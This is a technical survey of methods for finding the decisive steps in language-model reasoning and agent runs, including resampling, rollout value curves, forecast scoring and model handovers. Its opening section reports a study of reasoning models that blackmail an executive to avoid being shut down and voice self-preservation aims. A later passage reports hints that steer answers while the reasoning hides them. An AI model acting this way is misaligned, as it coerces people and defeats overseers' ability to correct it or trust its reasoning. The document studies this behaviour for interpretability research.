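Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails showing that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

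All kinds of sentence looked about equally important under the original measure, but plans scored higher under the revised one, such as a plan to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair. Plans tended to return after deletion, so a single deletion had understated their importance. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was close to zero, at 0.001 to 0.003.

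Plans probably score as more important on the revised measure partly because of how it defines importance. It estimates what would happen if the model never had the idea, which is a much larger change than losing one sentence. A model that never states a plan to blackmail can hardly go on to blackmail anyone, because the plan and the act have almost the same content.

The self-preservation result is harder to explain this way, since removing self-preservation statements everywhere left the outcomes almost unchanged. This is evidence that such statements don't cause the blackmail, though it doesn't rule out a motive that the model never writes down. Macar and colleagues describe the result as suggestive, not definitive.

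They also compared resampling with the common practice of inserting a sentence by hand. At chosen points in the blackmail scenario, they added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar thoughts. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models usually had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones.

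In mathematics this last comparison was reversed, at 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Longer borrowed passages can help. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, 2026) found that as little as 20% of a stronger model's reasoning could let a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed. But if inserting a single sentence the model didn't write changes nothing, the model may only have ignored it.

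### Influence without a decisive sentence

Resampling sometimes shows that no single sentence is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favored it. They picked 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of each chain after a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning.

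The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so it worked partly by preventing second thoughts. A reviewer reading one of these transcripts would find no single false step and no mention of the hint, which was the real cause.

*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* notes that steps in visible reasoning may also be decorative or even misleading while the final answer stays the same. Resampling can identify a decorative sentence, because deleting it doesn't change the answer, but it can't detect computation inside the model that is never written out.

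When effects are small, pooling many runs helps. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, sampled one continuation from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. On one résumé, stating that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of "yes" decisions by 7.5 percentage points. On another, mentioning that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Chains of thought containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a "no" decision 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. This design measures the average effect of each kind of sentence across runs, whereas sampling 100 continuations per sentence measures the effect of each sentence in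 one particular run.

### A model compared with itself

Resampling finds the points where a model's own choices vary and the variation affects the result. The model may not outperform another model at those points, and none of these experiments shows where it does.

Suppose a strong model always notices that a leading zero doesn't count, and a weak model never does. When we resample the sentence where the strong model says this, every replacement will mean the same thing. The filter will remove them all, and the sentence will get no score, even though it may be the whole reason the strong model wins. Now suppose that at some other point both models choose the right plan half the time. That choice will score highly for both, but neither has an edge there.

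Resampling measures the same effects of random choices that AIVAT, the luck correction from poker, subtracts. It is well suited to explaining why an agent failed on one attempt and succeeded on another, but to find one agent's edge over another, the analyst also needs to know what the other agent would have done at the same points.

### From sentences to tool calls

The method takes a lot of computation even for a single answer. A solution of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the original 4,200-token solution, the model has to write about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later investigation than for live monitoring.

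Resampling results might be used to train a detector that needs less compute. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon used more than 200,000 continuations from four small reasoning models to find the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with a user's mistake. Simple classifiers could then detect these sentences from the models' internal activity with 74–85% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer needs access to the model's internals to use these classifiers.

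*ToolAnchor* (2026) narrows the search in runs of tool-using agents. A teacher model reads a failed run and predicts the round at which a correction would have helped most, and new runs by the weaker student model test that prediction. This method needs far fewer continuations, but it can miss any round that the teacher fails to identify.

With agents, the analyst also has to decide how much to delete. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) keeps the agent's reasoning and resamples only the tool call that follows. As the paper notes, resampling the call achieves nothing if the reasoning already specifies the action. A tool call that never varies under this test may still be decisive, because the agent may have chosen it a few sentences earlier. If a call has changed files or sent a message, the analyst also has to restore the environment. *SWE-Replay*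 (2026) does this for coding agents, although its purpose is to find better solutions.

Researchers studying why agents behave badly have found it more productive to change what the agent reads. In *Why Did My Model Do That*, Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a fundraising email to improve, along with company files showing that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model warned investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics wasn't the reason the model gave most often. Such experiments can identify what in the environment caused an action, but they don't show at which step the agent decided on it.

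*Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closest to resampling a single step of an agent's run. It uses AgentClinic, a simulated clinic in which a model acts as a doctor and must reach a diagnosis. For each of three models, the researchers took 200 runs from 20 cases with mixed results, kept everything up to the final turn, and had the model give its diagnosis ten more times. All ten results agreed in only 40–61% of runs, depending on the model. In 17–34%, the same history led to both correct and incorrect diagnoses often enough that the result was still uncertain until the model gave its final answer. This share would probably be lower across all cases, because the researchers chose these 20 for their mixed results.

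## Estimating an agent's chance of success partway through a task

The simulated-clinic experiment resampled only the last turn of each run. Resampling from every step would give the agent's whole win-probability curve, showing where it rises or falls. A chess engine can estimate this curve for a game, but no equivalent exists for an agent repairing software. The analyst has to run the agent many more times, train a predictor on old runs, ask a language model to estimate the probability, or settle for a score for partial progress.

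### What rollouts cost

Rollouts measure the value at a step directly, but they require a way to restore the agent's files and programs as they were at that step and a reliable test of success at the end.

If the true value is $p$, an estimate from $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Suppose the values at two neighboring steps are 0.5 and 0.6, and the analyst runs $n$ rollouts from each. The standard error of the difference is

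$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The difference of 0.1 equals two standard errors when $n$ is 196, so each point needs about 200 rollouts, and a 100-step transcript needs about 20,000. Rollouts average about half the length of a full run, so this takes roughly as much work as 10,000 complete runs.

Even with 200 rollouts per point, we would miss half of the steps whose true difference is exactly two standard errors, because noise pushes their estimates below that threshold. Catching 80% of these steps takes nearly 400 rollouts per point. And if none of the 100 steps changed the value, about five would still appear to change it by at least two standard errors.

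### Testing coarse segments first

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, drew curves for 47 failed runs with an average of only 331 rollouts each. Their agent had up to 100 steps to fix a real software bug. They first ran eight rollouts from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Where two neighboring points differed by at least 0.25, they tested the midpoint and kept halving the gap until they narrowed the drop to a single step. They then increased the number of rollouts to 32 at both ends of the largest drop.

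They also looked for a point of no return, the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. Sixteen failures with no successes meet that standard, so a run past this point may still succeed.

A coarse search compares only the ends of each segment. If step 22 lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.4 and step 24 raises it by the same amount, steps 20 and 25 will look the same and nobody will test the steps between them. The search would also miss a slow decline of 0.03 per step, because the total drop over five steps is only 0.15, which is below the threshold.

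The estimates are also noisy. With eight rollouts at each end and values near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, the same as the threshold, so the search will sometimes pursue a drop that isn't real and miss one that is. The drop that finally ranked as largest had 32 rollouts at both ends in only 13 of the 47 runs. In the others, the drop that Shen and colleagues had chosen to confirm shrank with further testing, and a smaller, unconfirmed one took its place. Such shrinkage is bound to happen when an analyst picks the largest of many noisy differences, and it also happened with the chess replays chosen after the result.

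*Finding Where in a Long Interaction a Stronger Agent Gains Its Edge* fitted each set of estimates with a curve that can never rise, then measured the drops in the estimated chance of success. This keeps noise from creating false drops, but it also flattens real recoveries, and two sets of estimates had clear recoveries.

Many tasks offer nothing to measure because the agent solved them in all eight of its first attempts (77 of the 150 tasks) or in none (28). Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, and the failed runs studied came from these. The chance of success can also fall simply because the agent is running out of steps, since a rollout from step 80 has only 20 left. The researchers repeated some rollouts with the full 100 steps to separate this effect from the damage done by the agent's choices.

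### Predictors trained on earlier runs

Once trained, a predictor needs no new rollouts. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained predictors on the internal activity of three small models as they worked on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. These predicted success better than methods based on the text the models produced. The approach requires access to the model's internals and finished runs with known outcomes.

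A predictor of this kind estimates how often past runs succeeded when they looked similar. It will miss a decisive step if that step looks ordinary to it. The method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) makes this easy to see. It sorts steps into a few states, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and counts how often runs move from one state to another or end. The value of state $i$ is then

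$$v_i = r_i + \sum_j Q_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $r_i$ is the probability of succeeding directly from state $i$ and $Q_{ij}$ is the probability of moving to state $j$.

For example, suppose an exploring agent keeps exploring 50% of the time, starts editing 40% of the time and fails 10% of the time. From editing, it succeeds 50% of the time, fails 30% of the time and returns to exploring 20% of the time. Solving the two equations gives exploring a value of 0.48 and editing a value of 0.60. Every edit gets the same 0.60, even one that breaks the program. The method includes checks on whether the states describe the runs adequately. It passed them on seven sets of controlled traces, but the paper leaves raw runs on software bugs to future work.

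### Asking a model for the odds

Asking a language model for an estimate takes much less compute than running rollouts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. At three points in each run, they showed the work so far to another copy of the same model and asked it for the probability of success.

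| Model | After 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Confidence fell in successful runs as well as failed ones, so a falling curve here is not a reliable sign that a run was going wrong. The averages for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38.

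Those models are about a year old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models acting as embodied agents to forecast how much of a task they would complete. The models first expected near-complete success, then gradually lowered their forecasts toward the actual result. Even after finishing, they generally overestimated how much they had done.

A value estimate for a step should use only what had happened up to that step. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, gave several models complete records of simulated household chores, with the outcome labels hidden, and asked after each action whether the task would succeed. One of them, JEV, gave an average of 0.63 to actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. The scores are so close because the model could see how each run ended, which made the correct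 answer the same at every step of that run.

When Liu and colleagues asked instead whether each action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. A small model trained on these scores completed 82.9% of its tasks, compared with 69.3% for one trained on the answers to the first question and 72.8% for one trained on outcomes alone. But a rating of how much an action helped isn't a probability of success, so the ratings don't add up to the change in value over a run.

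A prompt in *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, goes further. It tells the model that the run failed and instructs it to find the critical mistake and produce a success curve that drops there and ends below 0.2. The curve will therefore drop whether or not any single step decided the run. It may still be useful for training, but it only shows where the model placed the mistake.

### Counting milestones

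Some tasks have parts that a program can check, so an evaluator can score progress without estimating probabilities. But somebody has to define the parts and write the checks in advance, and the steps between checks get no credit.

Progress on parts of a task can also be misleading. One of the chores is to put a heated mug on a side table. Liu and colleagues found that models often put the mug on the table without heating it, because placing it was the easier requirement to meet. A score that counts satisfied requirements would rise then, although the agent would have to pick the mug up again to finish the task.

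### Checking a whole curve

An evaluator usually can't compare a predicted curve with the true one, because only the run's outcome is observable. Raghu and colleagues show that the usual ways of checking forecasts against outcomes can pass a curve that is badly wrong.

One common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. It depends only on how the forecasts rank the runs, so squeezing them all into the range from 0.90 to 0.91 in the same order leaves it unchanged, even though they are no longer useful as probabilities.

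Calibration measures check whether forecasts match success rates, for example whether 70% of the runs given a forecast of about 0.7 succeed. Suppose that at some point half of all runs have a 0.2 chance of success and the other half have a 0.8 chance. A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the runs succeed. Forecasting the overall success rate at every step would therefore pass this test without showing which steps were decisive.

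Another approach scores the average of each curve, which can reward exaggeration. Suppose a run's chance of success starts at 0.5, then moves to either 0.7 or 0.3. An honest curve averages 0.6 or 0.4. But the forecaster's best strategy is to double the change and report 0.9 or 0.1 at the second point, because the average is then 0.7 or 0.3, which matches the run's actual chance at the end.

The Trajectory Proper Score, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, scores every forecast $F_t$ separately against the final outcome $Y$ and takes a weighted sum:

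$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(F_t, Y)$$

The evaluator fixes the weights $w_t$ in advance, and all must be positive. By default, earlier steps weigh more. In the main version, $S$ is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome, so it is $\log F_t$ after a success and $\log(1-F_t)$ after a failure. Scores are negative, and higher is better.

This rule is strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probability at every step. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.50 on average, while 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.95 scores −0.64. In the calibration example, the correct forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would also average −0.50 and the constant 0.5 would average −0.69, so this score distinguishes two forecasters who do equally well on the calibration test.

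Raghu and colleagues tested the score on the confidence that Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, stated at each step. On Tau2-Bench, a test for conversational agents, the model nearly always said 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, but only 44% of runs succeeded. The researchers then used half of the runs to work out how to adjust the stated numbers in the other half. This changed 0.90 to roughly 0.33 and 1.00 to 0.47. The table compares the stated and adjusted numbers with a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. The other two tests consist of questions that take several steps to answer.

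| Test | Runs | Stated confidence | After adjustment | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 201 | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 |
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 |

On Tau2-Bench, the adjustment greatly improved the score but barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.623 to 0.611. Even the adjusted forecasts were hardly better than the constant forecast. At every step, the model's stated confidence evidently contained very little information about which runs would succeed.

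A good score on this measure still wouldn't prove that a forecaster can find decisive steps. On 105 of its 150 tasks, the coding agent described earlier either always succeeded or always failed. A forecaster who recognized those tasks could forecast a constant chance near 1 or 0 and score very well without finding any decisive steps. A harder and more relevant test would be to score better than a constant forecast equal to each task's own success rate. The guarantee also concerns averages over many runs. A single run's outcome can't show whether the rises and falls in its curve were right.

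### Runs that reach the step limit

Many runs stop because they reach a step limit. If the limit is part of the task, such a run has failed. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent would have succeeded eventually, the outcome is unknown. Leaving these runs out removes many of the hardest cases. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, completed runs averaged about 10 steps, and 145 runs were unfinished at the 30-step limit.

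The exact solution is to estimate the chance $q$ that the stopped run would have succeeded if it had continued, then score each of its forecasts against both possible outcomes:

$$q\,S(F_t, 1) + (1-q)\,S(F_t, 0)$$

The easy approximation sets $q$ to zero, which counts every stopped run as a failure. To test this, Raghu and colleagues continued 87 stopped HotpotQA runs up to ten times each. About 68% of the runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time, and the average chance of success was 24%. Using the estimated chances instead of zero lowered the forecaster's score from −0.469 to −0.574.

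On WebShop, where they used the approximation, adding the stopped runs *raised* the score from −0.816 to −0.657. The forecasts were already low, and low forecasts score well on runs that the evaluator counts as failures, so the score rose even though the forecasts were no better.

The method also assumes that the limit doesn't depend on how well the run is going. The researchers excluded another 192 WebShop runs that ended because the agent produced malformed output, since such output is a sign that a run is going badly. For the same reason, the method doesn't cover runs that an overseer stopped because they looked bad.

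### A curve on which no step is special

It is easier to judge whether a curve contains decisive steps with a baseline for what it would look like without any. Ord (2025) provides one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord analyzed 170 tasks that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had used to compare agents' success rates with the time skilled people need. The success rates roughly fit a model with a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't failed yet has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time.

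For a task of length $T$ and an agent with half-life $h$ that has got through the first $s$ minutes without failing, the value is

$$v(s) = 2^{-(T-s)/h}$$

If the half-life is one hour and the task takes two, the value starts at 0.25. It reaches 0.35 after half an hour, 0.50 after an hour, 0.71 after an hour and a half, and 1 at the end. The value rises only because less of the task remains, so an analyst shouldn't credit the agent's later steps for the increase.

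A failed run follows the same curve until it fails, then drops to zero. The drop is 0.35 if the failure comes after half an hour and 0.71 if it comes after an hour and a half, although the risk of failing was the same at both moments. The largest drops therefore tend to come late in the run, even when no part of the task is harder than another.

In this model, a stronger agent's edge is also spread evenly over the task. An agent with a two-hour half-life would complete the same task 50% of the time instead of 25%, because its chance of failing in each minute would be about 0.6% instead of 1.1%.

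Ord's model would be undermined if the hazard rose or fell during a run, if repeated runs of the same task kept failing at the same step, or if agents recovered from serious mistakes or lost their chances gradually. The curves that Shen and colleagues drew provide some evidence of gradual loss. In Ord's model, a run is sound until one fatal failure, so every failed run should lose its chance of success in a single drop. But in at least 28 of the 47 failed runs, no single drop made up half of the total loss. Noise and the shrinking step budget may explain some of this, but probably not all.

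### Does the hazard change during a task?

In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a new analysis of METR's data that fitted a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. Every model had a $k$ below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a $k$ of about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

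That doesn't follow, for a reason Ord had already raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks, so a single constant hazard would predict 20% for two-hour tasks, but it completes 36%. The hazard seems to fall only because nearly all successes on longer tasks come from the easier half.

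*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. A fitted $k$ of 0.6 shows only that the true $k$ within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. If two successes on the one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task shorter than two hours, the hazard is rising. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the results for nine of ten leading models did so in the basic analysis, but none did when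 Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

This reanalysis assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption on long chains of arithmetic, where a program can check every step. Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 runs when they began a 48-step chain. The assumption also failed for a second model. Much of the effect came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt, which made even the early steps harder.

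Checking intermediate steps also allows a test without the assumption. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would equal the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was 50 percentage points lower on average, so for at least some problems failures accumulated faster in the second half. A constant hazard is clearly wrong for this task, and the error is in the opposite direction from the one Ord inferred. But these were arithmetic problems without tools, and it isn't clear whether agents repairing software behave the same way.

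Alternatively, task length may reflect difficulty rather than the number of chances to fail. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess, and reports that this explains the data about as well as a constant hazard does. On that view, success rates on tasks of different lengths don't show when in a run an agent fails.

### Smooth averages and uneven runs

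Tasks with a graded score allow evaluators to plot progress directly. *EdgeBench* (2026), a July study by ByteDance's Seed team, gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the eventual ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the average reaches half of it, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly the score rises. The fit explained 99.8% of the variation.

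Single runs looked quite different, with long plateaus, sudden jumps and some reversals. An average can be smooth even when every run consists of one jump, because if each run went from 0 to 100 at a different moment, the average at any time would be the percentage of runs that had already jumped. The fit did become steadily closer as the researchers averaged over more tasks. Other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, so the close fit is weak evidence for any particular account of how the agents improve.

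Progress in a single run can be much less even than the average suggests. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions over 12 hours and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 versions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Between the fourth and fifth hours, five useful submissions raised the part of the score for the motion of the two black holes from 64.2 to 89.0. That part counts for 30% of the total, so this increase added about 7 of the 24 points gained.

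Best-so-far scores are also an imperfect guide to value. They can't fall when an agent makes a harmful change, and they stay flat while it learns from failed attempts, even though its chance of improving later may be rising. *EdgeBench* provides some evidence that earlier work helps later attempts. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 after 12 continuous hours, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. But the agent also kept its files during the continuous runs, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the failed attempts.

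## Forking an agent's run and letting another model finish it

Progress curves show where an agent's own chance of success rises or falls. To find where it gains an edge over a weaker agent, an analyst can stop one agent partway through a task and let the other finish.

If the weaker agent succeeds in 20% of the runs it takes over just before the stronger agent's 30th action, and in 70% of those it takes over just after, that action raised the weaker agent's chance of success by 50 percentage points. Measuring this change at every step of many of the stronger agent's runs would divide the whole performance gap between the agents among the steps, as the performance difference lemma describes. The stronger agent can also take over the weaker one's runs, which shows where the weaker agent wasted chances that the stronger one could still have used. Each handover point needs many rollouts, so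 researchers have mostly tested only a few per run.

### Switching models at 30% and 70% of a run

Developers who plan to switch between models during a task often test their plans on logs of past runs. They assume that the rest of a logged run would have been the same if another model had taken one of the steps. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this assumption with live forks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix.

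One model works on a bug until it stops or reaches 50 steps. Gonuguntla then chooses the points 30% and 70% of the way through the run. For each point, a program starts a fresh copy of the original environment and repeats every command the model had issued up to that point. The other model receives the recorded conversation and continues to the end. In a control fork from the same point, the original model continues instead, which shows how much runs diverge by chance.

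The rebuilding seems to have worked. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one returned the same success or error code as before. A matching code doesn't prove that the output or the files were identical, but faulty rebuilding is unlikely to explain much of what followed.

The two models were Qwen3 with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the experiment took about 900 runs. In the table, "commands changed" is the share of commands one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the logged continuation into the new one. "Log still valid" is the share of the logged continuation that comes before the first difference.

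| Switch | Point | Commands changed, control | Commands changed, swap | Log still valid, control | Log still valid, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 14B | 30% | 67% | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| 4B to 14B | 70% | 49% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| 14B to 4B | 30% | 23% | 90% | 74% | 8% |
| 14B to 4B | 70% | 16% | 61% | 86% | 39% |

After an early swap, the new model's first command differed from the logged one in 74% of upgrades and 77% of downgrades. Scoring such a swap from the log would mean judging over 90% of the later steps in situations that never arose after the swap. Late swaps changed less, probably because more of the work was already done.

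The control forks also diverged from the original run, although both models ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token and should repeat itself exactly. Servers process requests in batches, which can cause small numerical differences that change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens. The 4B model's control forks diverged at least 90% of the time, and the 14B model's about half the time. Gonuguntla associates this difference with the formats used to compress the two models.

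A control fork measures only the noise of the model that began the run, so it can overstate the effect of switching to a noisier one. The 14B model's early controls changed their first command just 6% of the time, and early downgrades seem to raise that rate by 71 points. But the 4B model, which takes over in a downgrade, changes its own logged first command 35% of the time. Against that baseline, the increase is about 42 points, close to the 39 for upgrades. The comparison also counts any difference in wording as a change, even when the two commands do the same thing.

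### Five changed outcomes

Different commands matter to an overseer mainly if they change the result, which happened in five swaps. The 14B model fixed one bug that the 4B model had not, but only when it took over early. It fixed a second bug from both handover points. On a third bug, which the 14B model had fixed, the 4B model took over and failed from both points. None of the 359 control forks changed the outcome.

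All five changed outcomes were among the swaps, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they came from only three bugs. There were about as many swaps as controls, so if a changed outcome were equally likely in either, all five would fall among the swaps one time in 32. Counted by bug, the chance is one in eight. The controls also had few successes to lose, because the models that began the runs solved between 0% and 3% of the tasks. The larger model may also have had too few steps. In the hardest set of tasks, it used all 50 steps without submitting a fix in 24 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 for the smaller model.

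The experiment therefore shows that a run soon takes a different course after the models are swapped, but it produced too few successes to locate the steps where the larger model gains its edge.

### Why old logs can't replace live forks

Live forks take a lot of computation, so predicting a swap's result from logs would be convenient. One shortcut, log stitching, assumes that if model B solved a task alone, it would also solve it after taking over from model A. Gonuguntla had complete logs of both models' runs and could compare these predictions with the real forks.

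The predictions were right 97–100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three forks that succeeded and predicted two successes that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, since it would have been wrong only about the three successes. The predicted code changes also had little in common with the ones the forks produced, with text similarities of 0.00 to 0.11, where 1 means identical.

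Five cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the cause of the errors applies beyond these cases. B's logged run shows how B handles situations that B itself created. After a handover, B has to continue from A's half-finished edits and A's theory of the bug, neither of which appeared in B's log.

A more principled shortcut is to reweight the logged runs. Each of the old agent's runs counts for more if the new agent would have been more likely to take the same actions:

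$$w = \prod_{t=k}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $k$ is the step at which the new agent takes over, $a_t$ is the logged action, $h_t$ is the history before it, and each $\pi$ is the probability that an agent takes that action. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the analyst doesn't need to know how often a tool fails. The weighted average of the outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the new agent's success rate, provided the old agent had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

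Reweighting loses precision over long runs because the ratios multiply. With $n$ logged runs, the estimate is about as precise as one from $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ runs of the new agent. Suppose every step offers two actions, which the old agent chooses equally often. If the new agent chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, then over 50 steps it takes about seven logged runs to match the precision of one new run. If it chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, it takes about 4.8 million. Over five steps, the same 80/20 split takes fewer than five. Reweighting can work for a short stretch of a transcript, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer ones.

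Agents can also write an unlimited range of commands, so the old agent may have had almost no chance of writing the one the new agent prefers. Reweighting the log cannot recover the result of an action that is missing from it. Some estimators reduce the noise by adding a learned value model, but they then depend on that model's accuracy, which requires live forks to check.

### Handovers between more capable models

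*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) used models that solve most tasks of the same kind. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. The study took 58,000 runs to cover 500 tasks, seven handover points, both handover directions and four ways of passing on the history.

The edited files always stayed in place. The successor received the full history, a summary by one of the two models, or no history. The table gives the share of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model that each team closed, where 0% means the team did no better than the weaker model alone.

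| Passed on with the files | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| First model's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Second model's summary | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

When Sol took over from Luna, it closed 36% of the gap with the full history and 84% with the same files but no history. Most of the shortfall with the history therefore came from the text Sol had to continue, not from the state in which Luna left the code. The history helped when Luna took over from Sol, where Luna closed 79% of the gap with Sol's notes and 53% without them.

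Starting over could be better still. Opus solved 79% of these tasks when it worked from the original code, compared with 69% when it continued Haiku's run with the full history. Restarting was also cheaper, at $0.90 a task instead of $1.61, even including the cost of Haiku's abandoned work.

When Opus handed over to Haiku with its full history, Haiku closed 35% of the gap after handovers at the three earliest points and 61% at the four later ones, so Opus seems to have kept building its advantage as it worked. Luna closed 81% after early handovers from Sol and 77% after later ones, which suggests that most of Sol's advantage was already in place by the earliest handovers.

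Even the early handovers came well into the run, however. Ganz and colleagues timed handovers by when the first model's runs normally ended, and set the first at the step by which 5% of its runs on tasks of similar difficulty had finished. When Haiku went first, the early handovers came after about 36 steps on average, while a full Haiku run on the same tasks took 73. For Luna the figures were about 8 and 13. The study therefore can't show what a model gained in its first few steps. The later handovers also cover somewhat different tasks, since easy ones have often ended by then. Each task had only one run per condition, and there were no control forks in which a model took over from itself.

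The timing of an edge also depends on when the necessary information arrives. In another test, a user revealed the requirements one at a time over a conversation. Opus closed 86% of the gap when it took the later turns but only 31% when it took the earlier ones, because the full requirements were available only in the later turns. On questions that required long web searches, having Sol finish Luna's searches closed 96% of the gap, while having Luna finish Sol's closed 57%.

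### Handing over three steps earlier or later

Handover points only a few steps apart may be indistinguishable. In one of the simulated household chores in *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026), an agent had to put a clean ladle on a dining table. The cheap model picked up the ladle at its second action, then kept putting it down and picking it up again without washing it. Without a handover, it ran out of steps. A stronger model that took over after the ninth action finished the task in six more.

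A third model read failed runs like this one and marked the point where help would be most useful. Lei and Huang tested these points by starting the stronger model from saved states. Out of 34 runs, it succeeded in 21 from the marked point, 23 from three steps earlier and 18 from three steps later. These differences could be due to chance, and Lei and Huang had selected tasks that the stronger model could solve from the start.

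The timing of the handover still mattered when the possible handover points were further apart. A rule that timed the handover by signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, solved 159 of 274 tasks, while always handing over after 16 actions solved 137 at about the same cost. Forking may therefore be better for finding the stretch in which a run went wrong than for finding the exact step.

### The successor picks up old habits

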